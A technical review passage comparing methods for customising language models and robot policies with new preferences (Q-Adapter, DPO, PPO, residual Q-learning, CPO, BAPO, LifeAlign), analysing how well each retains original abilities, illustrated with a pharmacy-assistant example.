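Q-Adapter's win rates against supervised fine-tuning ranged from 53.8% in business to 63.8% in entertainment, and it had the highest rate in every domain. Its lead over the next-best method was 7 points in entertainment and nearly 5 in literature, but only about 1 in academy and business. With 1,000 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 1-point lead could easily be due to chance.

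Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek's chat model also compared the same answers in academy and entertainment. With both judges, Q-Adapter's lead grew to about 10 points in entertainment but shrank to less than half a point in academy. Li and colleagues call the results consistent across judges. All three judges did rank Q-Adapter first, but in entertainment GPT-4o ranked replay below supervised fine-tuning, while the other two ranked it above.

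The comparison also lacks the original model as a control. A win rate above 50% shows that a model's answers were better than those of the supervised fine-tuned model, which had become much worse at following instructions. The original Llama might have beaten it too, without learning anything about academic style. Li and colleagues remark that the DPO and PPO answers in one entertainment example resemble those of the base Llama model, and these two methods had win rates of 46% and 57% in that domain. Rates of 54% or 56% are therefore weak evidence of adaptation, though Q-Adapter's 64% in entertainment is much stronger evidence.

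Li and colleagues did include this control in an earlier version of the paper, from July 2024, which compared each method with the original Llama 3 8B. Q-Adapter and supervised fine-tuning both often beat the original, with similar scores. DPO also beat it in all four domains, while PPO's results varied. These experiments used very different entropy and retention weights, so they don't supply the comparison missing from the later ones.

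A language model's judgements may also differ from the preferences in the training pairs. Li and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions for each domain, for example asking GPT-4o to rank answers "from a perspective of academy", which left GPT-4o to apply its own standard of academic writing. The judging tool, AlpacaEval, has a reported correlation of 0.98 with human judgements, but that was measured with its standard instructions. The tool also corrects for answer length, because GPT-4o tends to favour long answers. The pharmacy chain could avoid most of these problems by having its pharmacists judge a few hundred new answers without knowing which model wrote them.

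### From helpful to harmless

The second test comes closer to the objective because data are available for both rewards. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset has one set of preference pairs about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Li and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 on the helpful pairs with DPO. They treated the result as the original model and customised it with the harmless pairs. GPT-4o then compared each customised model with a supervised fine-tuned one on held-out prompts from both sets. Q-Adapter did well on both sets, replay did about as well, and DPO did worse. The researchers left out PPO because they found its training hard to stabilise.

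The paper illustrates the difference with a request for a pumpkin pie recipe. The DPO model replied that it had no information on pumpkin pie, and the supervised fine-tuned model asked what the user meant. Q-Adapter's model gave a complete-looking recipe, which the paper presents as a successful combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. But the recipe has no eggs, which normally set the filling, and it calls for two tablespoons each of cinnamon and vanilla extract. A judge comparing it with a refusal will reasonably prefer it, so a high win rate doesn't show that the answers are correct.

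The July version gives exact figures for the same kind of test. Here the opponent was the model before customisation, so 50% would mean no change.

| Method | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Adapter | 42% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2% | 61% |
| DPO | 7% | 67% |
| PPO | 39% | 72% |

Q-Adapter and PPO have almost the same results. DPO and PPO both use a KL penalty, yet their helpfulness scores are 32 points apart. PPO even started from a model already fine-tuned on preferred answers. A KL penalty alone therefore can't explain why DPO forgot so much, which supports the view that the training procedure matters more here than the objective.

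However, PPO did not retain the original model's performance on every benchmark. On a shortened version of GSM8K, the original model scored 24% and Q-Adapter 21%, while supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO each scored 0.55%.

### Lost abilities or changed formats

Some of the sharpest drops in score in the July version may not reflect lost ability. HumanEval measures whether short programs written by a model pass tests. Llama 3 solved 54% of its 164 problems. After PPO training on the academy, entertainment or literature data, it solved none, and after training on the business data it solved one. Yet its estimated MMLU score stayed at about 62%.

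The HumanEval failures seem more likely to come from a change in format than from a loss of programming knowledge. It would be strange for a small adapter trained on literary answers to erase all knowledge of programming and leave general knowledge intact. If the model starts to introduce its code with a friendly sentence, the program can fail to run even though the code is correct. This is harmless when a customer reads the answers but a serious fault when software executes them. Reading a few dozen of the failed answers would show which explanation is right. The conference version doesn't include HumanEval.

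Q-Adapter's models solved 58% to 62% of the HumanEval problems, more than the original model. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The weights in the July version may have helped because they sharpen the original model's probabilities, which would have reduced random errors in the code if the evaluation drew random samples. With the later weights and Llama 3.1, Q-Adapter scored below the original model on every benchmark in every domain.

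### Changing the retention weight and the penalty

Li and colleagues repeated the helpful-to-harmless test with five retention weights. Between 0.001 and 0.03, larger weights generally gave better helpfulness results and worse harmlessness results, as expected from the objective. At 0.1, training could become unstable.

These runs are the closest the paper comes to an experiment without the retention term. They suggest that the term has some effect even at very small weights. It hardly affects a single token, but its effect can add up over an answer. If one answer's log-probability under the original model is 40 lower than another's, the retention term lowers the first answer's reward relative to the second's by 0.04 at a weight of 0.001 and by 1.2 at a weight of 0.03, which can be enough to outweigh an ordinary preference.

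The instability at a retention weight of 0.1 is puzzling, because that is only a tenth of the entropy weight. In the July version, retention weights from 0.05 to 0.5 worked well for harmlessness, and a weight of 1 gave the highest helpfulness and the lowest harmlessness. If the entropy weight in those runs was 0.1, as in the main experiments, the method worked well at ratios of retention to entropy weight from 0.5 to 5. In the conference version, it worked well at ratios from 0.001 to 0.03. These ranges don't overlap, so a customiser can't simply copy a setting from either version to a new model.

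The July runs did measure the result better. Li and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpful pairs and another on the harmless pairs, then used both to score the answers. The original model had learned from the same helpful pairs, so the helpfulness score is a fairly direct estimate of how much of the original reward the customised model kept.

The conference version also varies the weight of the squared penalty on the implied rewards. Weights from 0.01 to 1 all gave similar MMLU scores, which were higher than the score without the penalty. Adding the same penalty to DPO would show how much of Q-Adapter's lead on MMLU comes from the penalty.

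### How fair was the comparison?

Li and colleagues tried several values of two Q-Adapter settings but left DPO at its defaults. Every method here can trade adaptation against retention, and DPO would forget less with a larger KL weight, a lower learning rate or fewer training steps. A fair comparison would train each method at several settings and measure how much each one forgets at the same level of adaptation.

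In Li and colleagues' favour, Q-Adapter did better than DPO at both retention and adaptation, so its retention can't simply be the result of having learned less. But DPO may have done poorly on both because it was badly tuned. If the default settings trained it for too long, it could have lost general abilities and written worse answers in the new style. Gentler training might then have improved both scores.

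PPO failed in the business domain. Its score on MMLU Pro fell to 13.7%, where guessing gives about 10%. GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 23.1% and IFEval from 79.2% to 10.5%, and the model won only 42.5% of its comparisons with supervised fine-tuning. This run shows that PPO is difficult to train, a real disadvantage for a customiser, but it provides little evidence about how much of the model's original abilities a working KL penalty preserves. In the other three domains, PPO lost about 3 points on MMLU, roughly half as much as DPO did.

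The benchmarks are also an indirect measure of the original reward. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to give answers that people like, whereas MMLU measures how often it picks the right option from four. A customised model could keep all its knowledge but become rude or start refusing ordinary requests, and its MMLU score would not fall.

A more direct measure, taken from Q-Adapter's theory, is the log-probability of an answer under the original model. Li and colleagues could have generated answers to a fixed set of everyday prompts with each customised model and reported the average change in this log-probability. This would have added negligible computation for Q-Adapter, which already runs the original model for every token it generates. However, the average rises when a model becomes more predictable, so it would be best to report the KL divergence as well.

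### A separately trained adapter

Work on adapters for language models has continued. At a conference in 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, presented a small second model that corrects a large one. To choose the next token, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_1(a\mid s)\,q(a\mid s),$$

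where $q$ is the small model. This is Q-Adapter's formula with both weights at 1 and $\hat Q=\log q$. Training is different, though. On preference pairs, the small model learns to imitate the preferred answers, with a slight push away from the rejected ones. It never needs the large model during this training, so a customer could train it once and attach it to several models with the same vocabulary.

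Liu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF with Llama 3.1 8B and a 1-billion-parameter corrector. GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred ones in the dataset. Adding the corrector to a large model already trained with DPO raised the win rate from 68.0% to 72.2% on helpfulness and from 73.1% to 79.9% on harmlessness. For a large model trained only by imitation, the gains were 2.5 points on helpfulness and 1.4 on harmlessness. With 300 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

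The small model was trained on helpful and harmless pairs together, so this test measures added quality. It doesn't show how much of an earlier reward remains when a new one conflicts with it. Liu and colleagues' main results also don't include tests of general knowledge or mathematics after the correction.

The published experiments do build in a strong form of retention. With correctors below 7 billion parameters, the system ignores the corrector whenever the KL divergence between the large model's next-token probabilities and the corrector's is above 0.1. Suppose the pharmacy assistant says "Yes" 80% of the time and the chain wants to reduce this to 50%. The corrector would have to favour "Ask" by 4 to 1. Its divergence from the assistant would be 0.83, so the system would ignore it and the assistant would still say "Yes" 80% of the time.

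The corrector therefore acts only where its probabilities are close to the large model's. Multiplying two nearly equal sets of probabilities nearly squares them, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Some of the improvement could come from this sharpening. Sampling from the large model at a lower temperature would be a useful control.

### Parking, where the original reward is known

Researchers can only estimate a language model's original reward. In simulated control tasks, they can define the original reward themselves, hide it from the customisation method and use it afterwards to measure retention. They can also train another policy on the true sum of the two rewards to see roughly what a good compromise looks like.

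Li, Tang and colleagues did this in their work on residual Q-learning. In their hardest task, a car has to reach a parking space, and the new reward penalises it for touching the boundaries of parking spaces on the way.

| Policy | Successful parking | Episodes without touching a boundary | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.1% | 57.6% | −8.63 |
| Customised | 98.7% | 96.1% | −7.63 |
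| Trained on the true sum | 99.3% | 74.2% | −7.19 |

Customisation nearly eliminated the car's contact with the boundaries, and the car still parked almost every time. Total reward improved about 70% as much as it did with training on the true sum. The customised car avoided the boundaries better than the car trained on the true sum, but parked less efficiently. Li, Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the learned networks.

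They also customised a policy that had learned to park solely by imitating another policy. Customisation raised its success rate from 71% to 84% and reduced the share of episodes in which it touched a boundary from 89% to 34%. The penalty for touching a boundary apparently helped guide the car into its space. An original reward can therefore increase during customisation when the new reward happens to favour the same behaviour.

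Customisation also preserved the original behaviour well in the other three tasks. A cart balancing a pole stayed three times closer to the centre of its track and never dropped the pole. A car on a motorway moved almost entirely to the right-hand lane, which the new reward encouraged, and its success rate stayed at 97%. Its original reward fell by about 5%, but so did that of the policy trained on the true sum, so most of this loss was a sensible trade for the new reward. Adaptation was weaker in the third task, in which a car climbs a hill and the new reward discourages negative actions. Customisation reduced these actions by only 10%, compared with 34% for training on the true sum.

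### Why KL-penalised versions failed at parking

Li, Tang and colleagues also tried three alternatives on the parking task. One learned a soft Q-function for the new reward alone and applied a KL penalty each time it updated the policy. It parked successfully in 84% of episodes and avoided the boundaries in 70%. This method doesn't account for the original reward later in the episode, so it isn't optimal for the sum of the two rewards.

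Another alternative subtracted a KL penalty from the new reward at every step and trained on the result with an ordinary learning algorithm. Its success rate stayed close to zero throughout training. The researchers argue that a policy's probabilities can be close to the original's even if the policy cannot park.

The third result makes that explanation doubtful. Li, Tang and colleagues added the original policy's log-probability to the new reward, which gives an objective mathematically equivalent to that of residual Q-learning, but the resulting policy also failed at parking. Residual Q-learning succeeded, so the cause of the failure must lie in how the methods learn. The researchers suggest that the log-probability is a complicated function whose long-term sum is hard for a network to learn. Residual Q-learning keeps this function outside the network, which has to learn only the correction.

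On the parking task, Li, Tang and colleagues multiplied the retention weight by ten for the first 100,000 training steps of the successful method, so that the new policy would begin by copying the original. They found that this sped up exploration and made training more stable. If the failed versions were trained without this increase, it could also account for part of the difference in results.

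The car experiment has limited relevance to language models, because preference training normally starts from the original model's weights. Q-Adapter and DPO both start with a fluent assistant, while the car's new policy had to learn to park.

### Walking robots

Li, Tang and colleagues ran further tests on simulated robots that had learned to move forwards. The new reward encouraged the Ant and Humanoid robots to move sideways as well, and the Hopper robot to jump higher. Each figure is the sum of the original and new rewards.

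| Robot | Original | Residual Q-learning | KL penalty at each update | Trained on the true sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,587 | 6,913 | 6,373 | 6,642 |
| Humanoid | 5,515 | 6,127 | 6,210 | 5,772 |
| Hopper | 4,439 | 4,798 | 4,662 | 4,699 |

Residual Q-learning scored higher than training on the true sum on all three robots. This can happen because training on the true sum also stops short of its optimum, so its score is a useful reference but not an upper limit.

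Li, Tang and colleagues write that their method always had a higher total than the KL-penalised one, except for a Humanoid that had learned by imitation. There, the KL-penalised method's total was 9,307 and theirs was 7,610. They explain that simple imitation doesn't produce the kind of randomness their theory assumes, so the policy's probabilities are a poor guide to its reward. Their figures show a second exception, the ordinary Humanoid, where the KL-penalised method had a slightly higher average but was far less reliable, with a standard deviation of 1,661 against 19.

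The total reward can be high even when much of the original behaviour is lost. On Ant, residual Q-learning reduced the forward reward from 5,528 to 3,081, although training on the true sum also reduced it, to 3,546.

The researchers also customised versions of Ant and Hopper that had learned by imitation. On Ant, residual Q-learning raised the total reward from 5,281 to 6,760, while the KL-penalised version reached 6,050. The forward reward fell from 4,673 to 3,106 with residual Q-learning and to 1,962 with the KL penalty. On Hopper, residual Q-learning raised the total reward from 3,828 to 4,705 and the original reward from 2,755 to 3,336. The imitation-trained Hopper had earned less of the original reward than the one trained directly on that reward, so it had room to improve.

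Li, Tang and colleagues point to a more basic limitation. The original policy has to give useful action probabilities in the situations that the customised policy reaches, and these can be unlike any it was trained on. If a robot's original policy was trained only on walking forwards, it may not give useful probabilities for the next action once the robot is moving sideways.

### Customising by planning

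*Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) customises a robot without training a new policy. Its planner starts with the actions the original policy would take over the next few moments and generates many random variations of them. A learned model of the environment predicts where each variation leads. The planner scores each one by the new reward plus the weighted log-probability of its actions under the original policy. It then averages the variations, giving the best ones the most weight, and plans again after the robot has moved.

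A version that left out the log-probability, and so had no explicit retention term, achieved almost the same total as the full version on three of four simulated robots. On a running robot, for example, the total was 1,936 with the term and 1,940 without it. On the fourth robot, Ant, the term raised the total from 6,104 to 6,847. In the three easier cases, generating variations around the original policy's actions was apparently enough to preserve its behaviour. Q-Adapter's starting point may have a similar effect.

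A swimming robot in the same study shows how training on a sum of rewards can go wrong. The new reward penalised the robot for bending one of its joints. A policy trained on the true sum raised the total from −245 to −4, but its reward for swimming fell from 346 to 2 because the robot avoided the penalty by hardly swimming. Similarly, if the pharmacy chain gave the original reward too little weight, its assistant could learn to avoid giving bad advice by sending every customer to a pharmacist.

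The hardest test used GT Sophy, an agent that had beaten the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. It often cut across the grass, so the researchers added a penalty for leaving the track. The planner reduced the average number of off-course steps from 93 to 9, and the average lap time rose from 117.8 to 123.3 seconds. Improving the model of the environment with data from about 100 more laps lowered these figures to 4 steps and 122.9 seconds.

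Here, without the retention term, the car left the track at the first corner and couldn't finish a lap. Residual Q-learning, which trains a new policy, produced the most cautious driving, with fewer than one off-course step on average. But it took 130 seconds per lap and needed more than 80,000 laps of training.

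## Forgetting outside the preference data and over repeated customisation

The formula for the optimal customised model applies to every prompt, but training covers only the prompts in the preference data and, for each prompt, only the contexts that occur along its two answers. If the pharmacy chain collects 5,000 pairs, all about medicines that might interact, the training loss includes no questions about storing eye drops. The assistant uses the same adapter weights for both topics, so any update that makes it more cautious about interactions can also change its advice on storage.

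### What an adapter does with unfamiliar questions

Li and colleagues object that a KL penalty applies only to the training data, and they rely on the frozen original model to protect everything else. But the adapter learns from the same pairs, so its residual Q-values for questions about eye drops are extrapolations. Suppose a customer asks whether to keep some drops in the fridge. The original model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "Ask" 10%, and the pharmacists have no preference. With both weights at 1, the correct residual Q-values are equal and the probabilities should stay as they were. But suppose the adapter has learned from the interaction questions to value "Ask" 2 higher than "Yes", and does the same here. The probability of "Ask" becomes

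$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2}}{0.9+0.1\,e^{2}}=45\%.$$

The frozen model contributed odds of 9 to 1 for "Yes" to this answer, but the adapter nearly cancelled them. A DPO model whose log-odds had shifted by the same amount would also output "Ask" 45% of the time. With Q-Adapter's published weights, the frozen model would contribute odds of only 1.02 to 1.

Keeping a frozen copy makes customisation reversible, because the chain can switch the adapter off or send storage questions straight to the original model. Any LoRA adapter allows this as long as nobody merges it into the original weights. To protect unrelated answers automatically, an adapter would have to give every token nearly the same value wherever the pharmacists have no preference. Q-Adapter's loss does not encourage this, since its squared penalty also covers only the contexts in the training pairs.

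### Measuring drift on the old questions

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, put the mismatch into a formula. Suppose scores on an old task vary by at most $B$ and answers have at most $H$ tokens. Then training on something new can change the model's average score on the old task by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per token from the old model to the new one, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's answers. For the chain, these would be questions about eye drops. A penalty computed on interaction questions controls $\bar D$ only if the two kinds of question are similar enough.

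The bound is loose. With $B=1$ and 100-token answers, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 0.1, but a divergence of 0.02 per token permits a total loss. The bound is more useful for deciding where to measure the chain's drift than as a guarantee.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, on five tasks in succession, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

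| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

GRPO and GSPO are reinforcement learning algorithms common in reasoning training. The KL penalty reduced the loss here from 10.9 points to 6.5, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain in final accuracy across the three model sizes. After each task, their own method, CPO, records which weights changed most, and it penalises changes to those weights during later tasks.

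CPO doesn't need old data, but its record starts out empty, so the chain's first customisation would have no protection. If the developer had also published the model from before preference training, the chain could try to fill in the record by comparing the two versions.

### Holding on to the original answers

An earlier study, *BAPO* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), looked for forgetting on the training prompts themselves. It customised Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, for ten separate preferences: six styles, such as concise or friendly, and the same four domains that Li and colleagues used. With DPO, the model's original answer to a prompt became less likely along with the rejected answer. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't directly keep the original answer likely.

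BAPO adds a term for that third answer, $y_b$, which the original model writes before training begins:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BAPO}}=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}+5\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right).$$

The extra term penalises any fall in the original answer's probability but not a rise. Averaged over the six styles, the results were:

| Test | Original | DPO | BAPO |
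|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 79.8 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Social reasoning | 72.0 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| Honesty | 80.3 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| Preferred answer ranked above rejected | – | 93.2 | 97.8 |

The average losses under DPO were modest, and some other scores rose. The effect of the particular preference varied more. On the social science part of MMLU, the standard deviation across the six styles was 8.4 points with DPO and 3.0 with BAPO. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, BAPO's extra term made almost no difference. DPO reduced the average score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty from 67.4 to 63.9, and BAPO reduced it to 64.2.

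Lee and colleagues write that the KL penalty in both RLHF and DPO depends only on the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. This is true of DPO, but PPO computes the penalty on answers the model generates during training. Q-Adapter's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the tokens in the preference data, and the chain could add the same term to that loss.

However, the choice of prompts matters. In the ibuprofen example, the original model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, and with equal weights the pharmacists' preferences should reduce this to 28%. BAPO's term would add a penalty of $5\times\log(0.6/0.28)=3.8$ for that change, compared with 0.69 for an undecided preference pair, so it would work against the pharmacists' preferences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this kind of conflict. The chain could avoid most of it by applying the term to questions about eye drops, which requires only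 the original model's answers and no judgements from pharmacists.

### Training on a model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared imitation with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task, then measured its gain on that task and its average loss on others, including mathematics and safety tests. The imitation data came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, trained each model on its own attempts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

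| Training task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Training the model to imitate solutions to the arithmetic puzzles also made it much worse at conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after GRPO it was 42.0%.

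The KL penalty doesn't explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the balance of gains and losses stayed about the same, except for the Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also forgot little, although they learned less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model is protected from forgetting by *on-policy* data, meaning answers that it generates itself as training proceeds.

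A calculation for a single token makes this plausible. If "Ask" has probability $p$, training the model to imitate it raises its logit at a rate of $1-p$. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 whenever it chooses "Ask", the average rate is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.001$, imitation raises the logit a thousand times faster. A model that learns from its own answers mostly strengthens what it already does, so its other behaviour changes less, but it is also slow to learn anything new.

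Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a distribution that has two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitation moved probability out of the old hump to cover the new target, while reinforcement learning moved the new hump and left the old one largely in place. When the distribution had only one hump, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than imitation. It also began to forget when the new target was far away.

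Training on answers that the model had written beforehand did not prevent forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge from its own earlier correct answers, it lost 34.6 points elsewhere, more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating the larger model. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none.

Q-Adapter learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it lacks this protection. The chain could collect its comparisons in several batches, each from the latest version of its assistant. That would take more of the pharmacists' time, and the benefit for preference pairs is uncertain because Chen and colleagues tested only rewards for right and wrong answers. On-policy data also doesn't guarantee protection, since PPO uses it and still failed in the business domain.

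Later work has complicated the explanation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) examines distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities. On-policy answers did not consistently reduce forgetting compared with off-policy ones, and the learning rate mattered more. In some settings, students trained at a low learning rate reached top performance on the new task without damage to earlier abilities. Chen and colleagues also found that a lower rate reduced forgetting during imitation, but their model then never learned the new task as well as it did at a higher rate. The results may differ because a teacher's full set of probabilities carries more information than a single answer.

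*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) adds that the training target matters as well as the source of the answers. It studies models that learn from a copy of themselves with extra information in its prompt. Such a model can still drift even though it generates its own answers, because the copy's probabilities may differ from the original's in ways unrelated to success. The smallest change that makes success more common only moves probability from failures to successes, keeping the relative probabilities of answers within each group the same. The optimum of the customisation objective also has this form when the weights are equal and the reward is 1 or 0.

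### Training both stages together

If the developer's data were available, the chain could avoid a separate customisation stage. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) consider two objectives, DPO on preference pairs and imitation of answers to instructions, and compare training on them in sequence with training on both together. They prove that for some datasets training in sequence stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the objectives, however long each stage lasts. A method that alternates between the objectives approaches that compromise, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps.

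The alternating method, ALRIGHT, picks one of the two objectives at random for each step, with a probability that sets their relative importance. A variant, MAXRIGHT, picks whichever objective is currently further from its own best value. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with three different balances between the objectives:

| Method | MMLU | Win rate on preference data |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.7–73.2% | 57–66% |
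| Both losses at every step | 72.3–73.5% | 82–88% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7–75.5% | 86–88% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4–74.2% | 84–87% |

Joint training greatly improved the win rate but hardly changed general knowledge. Computing both losses at every step lengthened training by up to 58%, while alternating between them added little time.

These results are weaker evidence against a KL penalty than they may seem. Fernando and colleagues argue that such a penalty can't prevent forgetting when the data change between stages. But in the sequence they analyse, DPO comes first and the imitation stage has no KL penalty, so their theorem covers a second stage with no retention term. The customisation objective has a retention term, and its ideal optimum depends on both rewards.

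The chain can't alternate its own training with the developer's original training, but it could imitate this by asking the downloaded assistant several thousand everyday questions, saving the answers, and alternating between training on these and training on the pharmacists' pairs. Q-Adapter's replay baseline used only the training prompts, so it didn't test replay on a wider range of questions.

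### Customising the same model again

The chain has customised its assistant once so far. It may want politer answers next year, and later a different tone for its home-delivery service. Li and colleagues tested only one round of customisation, but say their framework allows more through additional adapters.

If each round treats the latest model as the original, we can apply the formula for the optimum repeatedly. Write $\kappa=\alpha_0/\tilde\alpha$ for the ratio of the retention weight to the entropy weight, $\pi^{(0)}$ for the downloaded model and $r^{(j)}$ for the new reward in round $j$. After $k$ rounds with the same weights,

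$$\pi^{(k)}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^{(0)}(y\mid x)^{\kappa^k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde\alpha}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\kappa^{\,k-j}\,r^{(j)}(x,y)\Big).$$

The downloaded model's log-probabilities are multiplied by $\kappa$ in every round, and so are the rewards from earlier rounds. These are their weights after three rounds:

| Ratio $\kappa$ | Downloaded model | First preferences | Second preferences | Third preferences |
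|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

At a ratio of one half, only an eighth of the downloaded model's log-odds remains after three rounds of customisation, even on questions where nobody expressed a preference. If the assistant originally said "Yes" 80% of the time, it says so 67% of the time after one round, 59% after two and 54% after three. Odds of a million to one against a nonsensical answer fall to less than six to one after three rounds. At a ratio of 2, the oldest influences become the strongest.

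Equal weights avoid both problems, and three rounds then give the same optimum as one round on the sum of the three rewards. But the chain must count each preference only once. If the chain retrained every month on the same pairs, which favour "Ask" by 1, with both weights at 1 and last month's model as the reference, the pharmacists would be no more certain after a year, but the odds for "Ask" would be about 40,000 to 1.

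With a ratio below 1, repeating the same preferences leads to a stable result instead:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tilde\alpha-\alpha_0}\Big).$$

This expression no longer depends on the downloaded model. At $\tilde\alpha=1$ and $\alpha_0=0.5$, the assistant would settle at saying "Ask" 88% of the time, whatever it said before the first round.

Each round of customisation could instead use the downloaded model as the reference. That stops the downloaded model's influence from shrinking, but the second round's optimum then contains nothing from the first round unless the first round's preference pairs are included in the data again. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) criticises reference penalties for preserving only what the reference model already does. In its experiments, a KL penalty produced smaller gains and more forgetting than replaying earlier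 material at the same learning rate. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds the same limit in a simplified mathematical model, where an algorithm with a frozen reference can preserve or reweight only the behaviours the reference already contains.

Each adapter added to Q-Adapter also increases the computation per token. Using the latest customised model as the original requires the output of every earlier adapter, so after $k$ rounds each token takes $k+1$ runs of the network. If the second adapter started from the downloaded model's logits, as the first apparently does, the published weights would erase almost all of the first round's effect before training began. A shift of 2 in the log-odds of "Ask", for example, would shrink to 0.02. Merging the first adapter into the network and starting the second from there would avoid this.

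### LifeAlign

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a method for aligning a model with successive preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six preference datasets in turn, covering areas such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.

The method has two main parts. The first is a modified DPO loss,

$$-(1-\sigma(r))^2\log\sigma(r),$$

where $r$ is the difference in implied reward between the preferred and rejected answers. It reduces the influence of pairs that the model already ranks well. At $r=2$, a pair has 4% of the pull it would have under DPO. The paper describes the loss as nearly identical to DPO for new pairs, but at $r=0$ the pull is already only 60% as strong. Training also mixes in old pairs from a buffer, which receives 20% of each dataset.

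The second part edits the LoRA update after each round. It first removes the update's weakest directions, treating them as noise. It then halves the component of the remainder that lies along earlier updates and keeps the component at right angles to them. For example, if the earlier update was $(1,0)$ and the new one is $(-0.6,0.8)$, the edited update is $(-0.3,0.8)$. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe the halved component as conflicting with earlier learning, but the method would also halve it if it pointed the same way as the earlier update.

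A language model judged the answers. The last column is the average change on the first five tasks from when the trained model learned each one to the end of training.

| Method | Final average score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset after another | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| Replay of old examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign without edited updates | 51.8 | −4.5 |
| LifeAlign without the modified loss | 55.6 | 0.0 |
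| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six datasets together | 57.0 | – |

Editing the updates helped more than changing the loss. The full method did slightly better than training on all six datasets together. It still performed well when the researchers reversed the order of the tasks and when they used a Llama model. On a Mistral model, however, the scores for earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points.

These scores come from the six preference tasks, so they measure how well the model kept the earlier customisations, not its original knowledge. Like CPO, LifeAlign has no record of changes from before the first round. LifeAlign would help the chain keep its pharmacists' caution when it later trains the model for politeness, but the formula doesn't protect the downloaded assistant's other abilities in a comparable way.

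### Adapters with almost no output on familiar text

A more direct way to protect those abilities is to train an adapter to do nothing when it isn't needed. In *Neutral Residues*, Signe Talla, Grave and Jégou (2024) used this approach when teaching a model a new language. They added small blocks to the frozen network, each with a gate that can reduce the block's output to exactly zero. If every block outputs zero, the network behaves exactly as it did before the blocks were added. During training, they mixed in some text resembling the original data and penalised any output from the new blocks on that text.

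They first extended a 1-billion-parameter English model to French. The table shows the prediction error on unseen text, where lower is better. "Proxy text" is English Wikipedia, used as a stand-in for the original training data.

| Method | English, no proxy text | French, no proxy text | English, 10% proxy text | French, 10% proxy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
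| Full fine-tuning | 0.874 | 0.755 | 0.811 | 0.758 |
| Neutral residues | 0.684 | 0.790 | 0.668 | 0.793 |

The original model's error was 0.663 in English and 1.175 in French. With 10% proxy text, LoRA raised the English error by 0.067, while neutral residues raised it by only 0.005. The English test used medical research papers instead of Wikipedia, so the protection against forgetting extended beyond the kind of text in the proxy data.

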